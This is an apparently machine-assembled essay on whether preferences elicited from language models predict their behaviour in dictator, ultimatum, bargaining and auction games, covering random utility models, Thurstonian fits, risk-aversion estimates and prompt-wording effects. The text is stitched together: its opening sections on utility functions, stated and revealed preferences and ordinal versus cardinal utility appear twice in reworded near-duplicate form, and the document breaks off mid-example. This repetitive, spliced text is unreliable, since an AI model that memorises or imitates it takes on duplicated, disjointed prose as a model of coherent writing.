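# Do Utilities Elicited from Language Models Predict Their Play in Bargaining and Economic Games?

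## Utility functions, stated preferences and the games

A language model's answers to questions about its preferences are often consistent enough that a researcher can summarise them with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions both to describe people and to predict what they will do. Research on language models has used them much more for description than for prediction.

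A language model might nearly always favour equal shares when asked to compare ways of splitting money between two people. The utility function fitted to those answers predicts that the same model, given 100 dollars to divide between itself and a stranger, will give the stranger 50 dollars. Having the model divide the money tests that prediction.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, make this division 100 times, and it gave away 50 dollars every time. They also put it on the receiving side of a similar game, where it had to name the smallest share of 100 dollars that it would accept, and it named 1 dollar every time. A general preference for equal shares predicts the gift, but it also predicts that the model would demand much more than 1 dollar, because refusing an offer would have left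 both players equal, with nothing. The model may mind unequal shares only when it has the larger one, which would explain both results, but the gift alone could not have shown this.

### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. A belief concerns a matter of fact, such as how likely a stranger is to turn down 20 dollars. A strategy is a plan of play for every situation the game can produce. The three are easy to confuse because an observer sees only moves. Someone who offers half of the 100 dollars may like equality, or may care only about money and expect the other player to refuse anything less. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) similarly warn in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in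 Large Language Models* that cooperation can come from concern for the other player, hope of a return favour, or a mistaken belief about what the other player will do, and that apparent selfishness can come from failing to plan ahead.

An ordinal utility function, the weaker of two kinds, represents only the order in which a model ranks outcomes. Suppose a model ranks a 50/50 split above 70/30, and 70/30 above 100/0, where the first number is its own share. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 1000, 2 and 1. An ordinal utility function requires the ranking to be complete (the model can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C).

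A cardinal utility function also represents how much better one outcome is than another. Researchers usually measure these differences with lotteries. They assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then look for the gamble between those two that the model rates exactly as good as a certain 70/30 split. If that gamble yields the best outcome 80 percent of the time, the 70/30 split has a utility of 0.8. These differences matter in any game with uncertainty, because a player choosing between a safe offer and a greedier one that the other side might refuse has to know how much better the greedier outcome would be, not just that it is better.

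Economists also distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, with no reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the distinction, largely because people's reports and choices often disagree.

Researchers who study language models use "revealed preferences" to mean either a model's answers to hypothetical cases or its choices between tasks it must then carry out. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether they endorsed a general principle, for instance that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then posed concrete cases, such as a self-driving car that must swerve or not, and counted the answers as revealed preferences. GPT-4.1's probability of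 following a given principle differed by 0.37 on average between the general question and the cases. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that answers about a hypothetical car reveal nothing, since the model faces no consequence. In their experiments, a model picks a task, such as sorting a shorter or a longer list, and then has to do it.

I think the objection is fair, and it reaches further than the car.

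## Utility functions, stated preferences and the games

A language model's answers to questions about its preferences are often consistent enough for a researcher to summarise them in a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions both to describe people's preferences and to forecast what people will do. Researchers studying language models have so far used them much more for description than for forecasting.

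A model might nearly always favour equal shares when asked to compare ways of splitting money between two people. If the same model then has 100 dollars to divide between itself and a stranger, the utility function fitted to its earlier answers predicts that it will give the stranger 50 dollars, but it may choose a different amount.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, put GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, through this division 100 times, and it gave away 50 dollars every time. They also put it on the receiving side of a similar game, where it had to name the smallest share of 100 dollars that it would accept, and it named 1 dollar every time. Refusing would have left both players with nothing, which is an equal outcome. A general preference for equal shares therefore predicts the gift correctly but is badly wrong about the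 minimum. Both results would fit a preference for equality that applies only when the model would otherwise get more than the other player. That explanation may be right, but the gift alone could not have revealed it.

### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. A belief concerns a matter of fact, such as how likely a stranger is to turn down 20 dollars. A strategy is a full plan of play for every situation the game can produce. The three are easy to confuse because an observer sees only moves. Someone who offers half of the 100 dollars may like equality, or may care only about money and expect the other player to refuse anything less. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*,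 Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) likewise warn that cooperation can come from concern for the other player, hope of a return favour, or a mistaken belief about what the other player will do. They add that apparent selfishness can come from failing to plan ahead.

An ordinal utility function, the weaker of two kinds, represents only the order in which a model ranks outcomes. Suppose a model ranks a 50/50 split above 70/30, and 70/30 above 100/0, where the first number is its own share. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 1000, 2 and 1. The ranking must be complete (the model can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C).

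A cardinal utility function represents how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. The usual way to measure these differences is with lotteries. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst 0, and the experimenter looks for the gamble between those two that the model finds exactly as good as getting 70/30 for certain. If that gamble yields the best outcome 80 percent of the time, 70/30 has a utility of 0.8. The size of the differences matters in any game with uncertainty, because a player choosing between a safe offer and a greedier one that the other side might refuse has to know how much better the greedier outcome would be.

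Economists also distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the distinction, largely because people's reports and choices often disagree.

Research on language models uses the word "revealed" in two different ways. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether they endorsed a general principle, such as sacrificing one life to save five. They then posed concrete cases, such as a self-driving car that must swerve or not, and counted the answers as revealed preferences. For GPT-4.1, the probability of following a principle differed by 0.37 on average between the general question and the cases. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed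 Preferences*, object that a hypothetical car scenario does not test revealed preference because the model faces no actual choice. In their experiments, a model chooses between tasks, such as sorting a shorter or a longer list, and then has to do the one it chose.

It is fair to object that a model's stated preferences are just talk because they have no consequences for the model. By that standard, most play in economic games is also just talk, since a model faces no consequences when it divides 100 imaginary dollars with an imaginary stranger. For prediction, it is more useful to distinguish utilities by where the measurements came from. Researchers fit an elicited utility to the choices a model makes when they ask what it prefers, outside the game they want to predict. They fit a game-inferred utility to the model's moves in a game.

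### Choices with noise in them

Ask a model the same question twice and it may answer differently, so a utility function needs a rule for turning numbers into probabilities. A random utility model supplies one. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher total at that moment. Better options win more often, but not always. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logit choice rule, also known as the Boltzmann or softmax rule:

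$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u_j}}$$

Here P(i) is the probability of choosing option i, u is an option's utility, and λ is the precision, which measures how closely choices follow utility. Suppose one of two options is better by one unit of utility. The chooser picks the better option 50 percent of the time at a precision of 0, 73 percent at 1, and 95 percent at 3, and this approaches 100 percent as precision grows without limit. Because the formula depends only on the product of precision and utility, doubling every utility and halving the precision leaves the probabilities unchanged. A fit to choices alone therefore cannot distinguish strong preferences from high precision.

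The economist Daniel McFadden derived the rule from a theory of choice in the 1970s. He treated each person's choice as fixed and the disturbance as whatever the analyst did not know about that person, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains. With a language model, the choice itself is random. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

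Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this sampling rule is exactly a random utility model. The raw scores serve as the utilities, and temperature is the inverse of precision. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can therefore read off quantities that an economist studying people would have to estimate.

This holds only for choices that take a single token, such as "A" or "B". When a model reasons at length before naming a price, the final scores depend on the reasoning it happened to sample. The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect a stable preference. Under the logit rule, the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. But Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third investment, plainly worse than one of the original two, could change how strongly a model preferred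 one of those two to the other. Moving an option to a different place in the list could also change its score.

### The games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum, here 100 dollars, and the other must accept the division. A purely self-interested dictator keeps everything. Many people give some of the money away, though the average gift is well below half. Because the recipient has no move, the dictator doesn't need to predict a reaction, so the gift reflects the dictator's preferences about as directly as a choice in a game can.

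In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this offers 1 dollar. People commonly offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often give up money to punish a low offer. GPT-4o's acceptance threshold of 1 dollar is the self-interested answer, but the same model gave away 50 dollars in the dictator game, where a self-interested player gives nothing. A proposer's offer is harder to interpret than a threshold or a dictator gift, because a generous offer may reflect kindness or a guess about what the responder will accept.

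In alternating-offer negotiation, the responder can refuse an offer and propose another, but the money shrinks with each refusal. For example, the first player might propose a split of 100 dollars, knowing that if the second player refuses, the sum falls to 60 dollars and the second player makes the final offer. Self-interested players reason backwards from that last round, where the second player could keep nearly all of the 60 dollars because the first would rather have a dollar than nothing. The first player therefore has to offer about 60 dollars at the start and keeps about 40. If there is no last round and each refusal loses a tenth of the money, the same kind of reasoning leaves the first player with about 53 dollars. People tend to open with offers closer to an even split than this reasoning implies, and they sometimes refuse an offer and then propose a split that would give them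 less than the one they refused.

Instead of haggling, bidders in a first-price sealed-bid auction each submit one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A bidder who values the item at 60 dollars gains nothing by winning at 60, so a self-interested bidder bids less. How much less depends on the number of rivals and their likely bids. In experiments, people usually bid higher than the standard theory for risk-neutral bidders implies.

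In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. For a bidder who values the item at 60, if the highest rival bid is 50, any bid above 50 wins at a price of 50, so bidding less than 60 doesn't lower the price and risks losing a good deal. If the highest rival bid is 70, winning means paying 70 for something worth 60. Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid whatever the rivals do, so bidders don't need to predict their rivals' bids. People still often bid above their value.

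### How a language model plays

A language model plays a game by responding to a prompt that contains the rules and a request for a move. In their dictator game, Wang, Yao and colleagues told the model that it was a helpful assistant and proposed a game in which it would divide 100 dollars with another player. They included an example in which the model keeps 60 dollars and gives 40, which might influence the answer, and then asked for one amount. They repeated each decision until they had 100 valid answers.

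How much those answers vary depends heavily on the model. The spread of choices, measured as a share of the permitted range and averaged over five decisions in four games, was 0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.22 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for people. The human figure reflects differences between people, whereas each model's figure comes from running one model repeatedly. Changing the question's format from a free answer to a list of 21 amounts shifted the average choice significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision.

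Payoffs are usually hypothetical, since nobody can pay a model in any ordinary sense. Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments, of which four described an imaginary payment scheme to the model, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. In their own tests, dropping the scheme made little difference to how consistent a model's choices were. That result does not rule out an effect on generosity, because a model could give away less while staying perfectly consistent.

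With human subjects, experimenters can also use money to assign preferences instead of discovering them. If a bidder can sell an item back to the experimenter for 60 dollars, the item is worth 60 dollars to that bidder, whatever the bidder thinks of it. Economists call this an induced value. For a language model, a sentence in the prompt induces the value, and small differences in wording determine how much the model's own preferences can affect its choices. When Wang, Yao and colleagues had models invest points in two risky assets, the instructions asked for solutions that "maximize your payoff". When the models divided points with another player, the instructions asked for solutions "that you like most". Asking for what the model likes most leaves the trade-off to the model, while asking it to maximize its payoff settles part of the trade-off in advance, so the choices depend more on whether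 the model can carry out the instruction. Auction experiments typically assign values outright, which leaves little for an elicited taste for fairness or for particular goods to predict.

### Two ways for a prediction to succeed

Predictive validity is how well a measurement made in one setting predicts behaviour in another setting that was not used to make the measurement.

Elicited utilities have rank validity if models that score higher on a preference when asked also act on it more in play, and level validity if they predict the right amounts. Suppose three models' utilities imply dictator gifts of 20, 30 and 40 dollars, but the models actually give 40, 45 and 50. These utilities have rank validity because they predict the order correctly, but they lack level validity because every amount is wrong, by as much as 20 dollars. If the predictions were instead 48, 50 and 52 dollars and the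 gifts were 51, 50 and 49, every prediction would be within 3 dollars of the actual gift, but the order would be reversed. A company choosing the tougher of two negotiating agents needs rank validity, while one that wants to know how much money its agent will concede needs level validity.

Even a ranking can depend on which answers the researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared how models rank values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in concrete scenarios. The correlation between the two rose substantially when models could answer the abstract questions neutrally but had to pick a side in the scenarios. When they could answer neutrally in the scenarios, it fell to around zero or below, because many models kept choosing the neutral answer.

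Whether elicited utilities predict play matters in practice because people already use language models to negotiate on their behalf. Buchanan and Foster point out that nobody can write down in advance what they would want in every situation an agent will meet. When instructions don't cover a situation, the agent relies on the model's own defaults. All twelve models they tested were risk averse when choosing among investments, some much more so than others. Bargaining theory generally expects a more risk-averse player to settle for less, so the more cautious models should get worse deals if the utilities measured on investment choices also apply in negotiation. Abels and colleagues tested a similar assumption for preferences about other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. They found that preferences elicited with standard tasks did not consistently predict play in games where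 those aims conflict.

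## Fitting a utility function to a model's stated choices

Researchers can elicit utilities from a language model in three main ways. They can ask it to choose between described outcomes, read the scores it computes just before it answers, or give it the choice tasks that economists use on people.

### Choices between described outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 one-line outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. A model that picks the kayak in 16 of its 20 answers prefers it to the other outcome with a probability of 80 percent.

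They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It treats an outcome's utility as a draw from a normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, with a mean μ and a spread σ that belong to that outcome alone. The chooser takes whichever outcome draws higher, so the probability of preferring x to y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

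where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If the two means are one unit apart and both spreads are 1, the chooser prefers the better outcome 76 percent of the time. If both spreads are 0.5, it does so 92 percent of the time. Software adjusts the means and spreads until these probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible, and each outcome's mean then serves as its utility. The logit rule works in much the same way, but with Gumbel disturbances and the same spread for every option.

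Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection of pairs and fit the utilities. They then ask about pairs whose means are still close together and whose outcomes have rarely come up, and fit again. In the later conference version of the paper, their default budget works out to about 9,000 pairs, or 7 percent of the total.

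GPT-4o's fitted utilities identified the option it preferred in 92.0 percent of pairs not used in the fitting, against 50.3 percent for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Across 23 models, this accuracy rose with general ability, correlating at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Cycles, in which a model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, became rarer with scale, and their probability fell below 1 percent in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. A utility function needs this property to predict choices about risky offers in the standard way.

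The utilities stayed similar when the questions were presented differently. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the new utilities correlated strongly with the original ones.

The order of the options sometimes changed GPT-4o's choice. When it had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. In both orders, it chose 10,000 dollars over the car and the car over 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference when the model has to pick one option. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50/50 preference, and this markedly improved the fit to held-out pairs across a wide range of models.

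The better fit is weaker evidence for their interpretation than it seems, because a fixed bias towards one label would also decide only the close comparisons and cancel out when averaged over both orders. Games don't include this averaging, so when a model sees an offer once, with "accept" listed before "reject", its choice reflects the bias as well as its preference.

The most important claim for games is that models act on these utilities. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire, and checked whether each model named the option with the highest utility. The share of such answers rose with scale and passed 60 percent in the largest models. Because these questions did not use the A-or-B format, a fit that had captured only a habit of answering with certain letters would have failed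 the test. But the model gives up nothing by naming a painting, and no other player is involved.

One of their training experiments also suggests that stated choices and free answers can diverge. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further on chosen examples) to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on unseen pairs rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, but the share of its open-ended answers that matched its top-rated option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent.

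A prediction about bargaining needs utilities for amounts, and the method can supply them. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare different quantities of the same good and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here N is the quantity of good X, and each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. Setting the curves for two goods equal gives an exchange rate between them. The rates for GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper notes that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright, so the answer depends on how the question is asked.

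Comparing utilities across models is harder than fitting them for one. The questions never describe the present state of the world, so each model's answers depend on its own assumptions about it. In Mazeika and colleagues' example, a model whose answers assume cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure. They saw little such distortion in practice. They also found that models' utilities become more similar as the models become more capable, which leaves less variation for predicting which model will bargain harder.

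### Scores read from inside the model

For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster run the model only once on each question and record the raw scores it gives to the tokens "A" and "B".

A short derivation shows why sampling from these scores amounts to a random utility model. Let u be a token's score and τ the temperature. Suppose that the software added τ times an independent Gumbel draw ε to every score and output the token with the highest total:

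$$U_i = u_i + \tau \epsilon_i$$

Token i wins if every rival's draw stays below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ. For a given ε_i, the probability of that is a product of Gumbel probabilities, one for each rival. Averaging over all possible values of ε_i leaves

$$P(i) = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{(u_j - u_i)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

which is the softmax rule. Since the same algebra covers every token a model produces, including the "time" that follows "Once upon a", Buchanan and Foster rely on six consistency tests to show whether the scores behave like preferences.

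Their options are investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return may vary. They tested seven open models (two each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and Ministral 3 8B) and five proprietary ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). For the proprietary models, they estimated preferences from repeated answers, as an economist would with people. A score of 1 is perfect on every test.

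| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with a permitted label | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Splits its choices evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Does not rank three portfolios in a cycle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
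| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the list | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models rank portfolios sensibly, but the strength of their preferences is unstable. GPT-4o's score of 0.30 on the last test corresponds to a more than fivefold change in the odds between the two original portfolios when an option nobody should want is added. For Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.12, the change is about fifteenfold.

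Buchanan and Foster argue that the failure on identical portfolios has no economic consequence, since either choice gives the same result. However, their appendix also reports inconsistent choices between portfolios that differ. They showed the open models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same label both times, and so switched portfolios. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of those where the two portfolios had about equal utility. A responder who receives an offer close to the least they would accept is also choosing between options of about equal utility, so order effects should be strongest near that threshold.

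To estimate attitudes to risk, they assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

where a positive β means risk aversion. They then measure how the gap between the scores for A and B responds to differences in return and in the risk term. Dividing one response by the other gives β. How strongly the scores respond overall cancels out, so β escapes the problem that a fit cannot tell strong preferences from high precision.

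Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral. These differences are large enough to change which portfolio a model usually picks. Given a choice between a 6 percent return with a standard deviation of 20 and a 12 percent return with a standard deviation of 40, Qwen 3 14B would take the riskier portfolio about 74 percent of the time by these estimates, and GPT-4o would take it about 23 percent of the time.

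The estimates also depend on wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated the measurement on the open models with a terse, tabular prompt and with a version that replaced some of the original words with neutral synonyms. The table gives β multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Original wording | Terse layout | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
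| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B drops from the second most cautious of the seven to almost indifferent to risk, then becomes the most cautious under the third wording. The ranking still has some meaning, since Gemma 2 stays in the top three and both Qwen models stay in the bottom three. But if rewording a question about portfolios can change a model's estimate this much, the estimate is an unreliable basis for predicting what the model will do in a negotiation, where almost all the words are different.

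Reasoning changes the estimates too. When Buchanan and Foster had four of the open models explain their thinking before choosing, β fell by almost half in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. The position of the options had a stronger effect on choices in all four. Models that play games often reason before they move, so preferences estimated from the first token may differ from those that guide their play.

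Buchanan and Foster also ran the procedure in reverse. They chose a value of β, calculated the score gap it implied for each pair of portfolios, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to produce those gaps. For targets of 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, and 0.0045, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456 on pairs not used in training. Both targets fall outside the 95 percent intervals implied by their standard errors, although they say the intervals contain them. The misses are small in absolute terms.

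This is good evidence that the estimator works, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, which they don't with an ordinary model. The fine-tuned models also became almost perfectly even-handed between identical portfolios. Training had directly rewarded both this and ignoring irrelevant options, but the score for ignoring irrelevant options rose only for the first target (from 0.92 to 0.95) and fell to 0.80 for the second. All the tests used portfolios, so they don't show whether a model trained to have a particular attitude to risk would bargain accordingly.

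### Price lists and allocation budgets

Economists have standard tasks for measuring particular preferences, and researchers can give a model many of them; Abels and colleagues used fifteen. Researchers use each task to narrow down one or two quantities, usually by assuming something about the shape of the utility function.

A price list is a series of choices in which one option stays fixed while the other improves. A typical list offers a choice between a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars and a certain sum that rises from 10 to 90 dollars. Someone who gambles when the certain sum is 30 dollars but takes the money at 40 values the gamble at between 30 and 40 dollars. If utility has the form x^a, where x is the amount of money, then a lies between 0.58 and 0.76. If a were 1, the person would be indifferent to risk. The list gives an interval for a only if the chooser switches once, so it doesn't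 give one for a model that switches back and forth.

Mazeika and colleagues used much the same design to measure patience. Models chose between 1,000 dollars now and 500 to 30,000 dollars after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted a curve to the choices to find the later sum that the model valued the same as 1,000 dollars now. If that sum is 1,250 dollars after a year, the model discounts a year's delay by a factor of 0.8. GPT-4o's discounting was close to hyperbolic, as people's tends to be. In hyperbolic discounting, the value of money falls steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without a consistent curve from the main analysis, so the results cover only models for which the method worked.

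A list like this can't fully separate impatience from a declining interest in extra money, because a chooser who finds 1,250 dollars barely better than 1,000 will also ask for a lot in return for waiting. The distinction matters for negotiation because impatience should weaken a player's position, but only if the wait itself makes a deal worth less to the player. When the rules shrink the sum after each refusal, the player's patience may not matter.

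In an allocation budget task, the chooser divides tokens between two uses instead of picking an option from a list, and the experimenter varies what a token is worth in each use. This can distinguish motives that a single dictator game cannot. GPT-4o's gift of 50 dollars out of 100 is consistent with a preference for equality, but also with a wish to maximise the two players' combined earnings, because the total is 100 dollars whatever the gift. If every dollar given away becomes three for the recipient, a player who wants equal payoffs gives 25, while one who wants the largest total gives all 100. Budgets that divide money between two assets reveal attitudes to risk in the same way.

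With enough different budgets, a researcher can also check whether any sensible utility function could have produced all the choices. No such function exists if a player picks one division when a second would have cost less, and picks the second when the first would have cost less. Players of almost any character can pass this check, including one who always keeps every token and one who always equalises payoffs.

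Researchers can estimate inequality-aversion weights from a model's choices on lists of equal and unequal splits, but none of these tasks measures the model's predictions of what an opponent will do.

### What held-out accuracy measures

Mazeika and colleagues report 92 percent accuracy in predicting GPT-4o's answers to questions held out from the fit. This shows that a single ranking accounts for most of the model's answers, but not what the ranking is about. It doesn't establish predictive validity, because the held-out questions used the same outcomes, format and instructions as the questions used for the fit.

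A program that always prefers whichever description comes first in the alphabet would choose consistently and never produce a cycle. A Thurstonian fit would assign a high utility to asteroids and a low one to winning money, and would predict held-out pairs almost perfectly. Nobody would expect those utilities to predict how the program divides 100 dollars. The comparison with a random chooser rules out noise as an explanation of the 92 percent accuracy, but it cannot rule out a consistent rule that applies only to questionnaires. GPT-4o's choices between a car and various sums of money are encouraging because they suggest that its rule has to do with value, which the accuracy score alone could not show.

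The score also measures only whether the fit predicts which of two options the model prefers. A fit can predict 92 percent of these preferences correctly and still be wrong about the size of the utility differences, which predictions about risky offers depend on. The outcomes are also of limited use for predicting bargaining, because an outcome such as "You receive $5,000" leaves out what anyone else receives. A bargaining outcome is a pair of payoffs, and the utility of one payoff alone does not determine the utility of the pair.

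### Neutral answers and concrete cases

Forcing a model to pick a side may also distort its ranking. *Mind the Gap* covered 24 models, 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" in the abstract questions raised the correlation between its stated ranking and its choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The most decisive model gave one of these two answers 48 percent of the time, and the least decisive did so 100 percent of the time.

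This result supports a defence of elicited utilities, which is that some of the gap between what models say and what they do comes from bad questions. A model asked to choose between creativity and adaptability may have no preference, but a forced choice produces a weak one, which is then counted like any other. If the model can abstain, the preferences that remain are firmer and carry over better to concrete cases. Buchanan and Foster's results also support this defence, since position had no effect on the choice when one portfolio was clearly better.

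Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract questions worked best in *Mind the Gap*, and it is also the right setup for predicting play, because a responder has to accept or reject and a proposer has to name a sum. For the same reason, the collapse in correlation when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers is less of a worry for games. The evidence concerns moral values, though, so the correlation of 0.7 may not carry over to dividing money.

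Filtering also has drawbacks. A neutral answer may reflect caution instead of indifference. When Gu and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between two answers to questions about general principles, it replied neutrally 84 percent of the time, though it did take sides in concrete scenarios. They suspect that its training led it to avoid committing to principles. If so, a filter would remove real preferences along with the manufactured ones. The filter also drops close comparisons, and the outcome of a bargain can depend on one, such as whether 30 dollars out of 100 is just enough to accept.

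A further experiment in *Mind the Gap* poses a problem for the defence. *Mind the Gap* put each model's own filtered ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then followed the ranking more closely, but many followed it less closely, including those in the Claude family. Reminding a model of its own priorities should at least not make it follow them less. A list of 16 values may be too long to apply, since earlier work cited in the paper found larger gains with three values than with six.

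Gu and colleagues measured how much models' preferences change between general principles and specific cases, using 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases. For GPT-4.1, the average difference in probability was 0.20 on fairness, 0.47 on risk and 0.62 on reciprocity, which means responding in kind to how others behave. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, all three averages were between 0.25 and 0.29. These figures are rough because each category has only four to six questions, but they suggest that GPT-4.1's stated views on fairness may be a safer basis for predicting its play than its stated views on reciprocity.

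Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but declined to steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, although someone could hold both views without contradiction. They also asked what people in general look for in a partner, and then what the model would choose in a particular person's place. The first answer is a belief about other people, which need not match the model's own preference.

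In one of their cases, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to what they contribute. When told that a colleague who contributed 5 percent less was insisting on equal bonuses, it said that the colleague wanted to maximise his own pay. When the prompt made the model the one who contributed less, it explained the same demand by saying that performance is hard to measure. Although the question is about motives and no money changes hands, the model's view of a fair claim changed depending on who made it. In a bargaining game the model is always one of the two parties, but utilities fitted to questions about how two other people should split a sum would miss that change.

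## Turning a fitted utility into a prediction that can fail

A fitted utility function ranks outcomes, but a player in a game chooses a move, and the outcome often also depends on the other player's move. To predict a move from the utility function, a researcher has to make several assumptions about the model, any of which could be the reason a prediction fails.

### From outcomes to moves

The game's outcomes have to lie within the range on which the researcher fitted the utility. A responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, and Mazeika and colleagues' logarithmic curve for quantities of a good falls towards minus infinity as the quantity approaches zero. Taken literally, the curve makes rejection infinitely bad, so it predicts that a model will accept even a single cent. A curve that works well for thousands of dollars can therefore be useless for predicting whether a model will reject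 a very low offer.

The model's preferences over outcomes also have to affect its actions, not only its answers to questions. A model might rank equal splits highest on a questionnaire and still pursue the best price when prompted to act as a negotiator.

In most games the model also needs some belief about its opponent. A utility function contains no such belief, so the researcher has to ask the model for it, estimate it or assume it.

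Predicting play in games with several rounds requires an assumption about how far ahead the model plans. In the negotiation where a refusal shrinks 100 dollars to 60, a self-interested player who plans for both rounds offers about 60 dollars, but one who considers only the current round might offer 1 dollar. Abels and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing predictions with play in only the final round of each game, when no later decisions remain.

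Finally, a choice rule must specify how often the model will depart from its best move. The precision estimated from a questionnaire may be wrong for a game.

### One low offer, three explanations

Suppose a proposer has 100 dollars, can offer 10 or 50, and offers 10. Responders accept 10 dollars 60 percent of the time and always accept 50.

The proposer may be selfish. A player who cares only about money and knows how responders behave expects $54 (0.6 × $90) from the low offer and $50 from the equal one, so the low offer is better.

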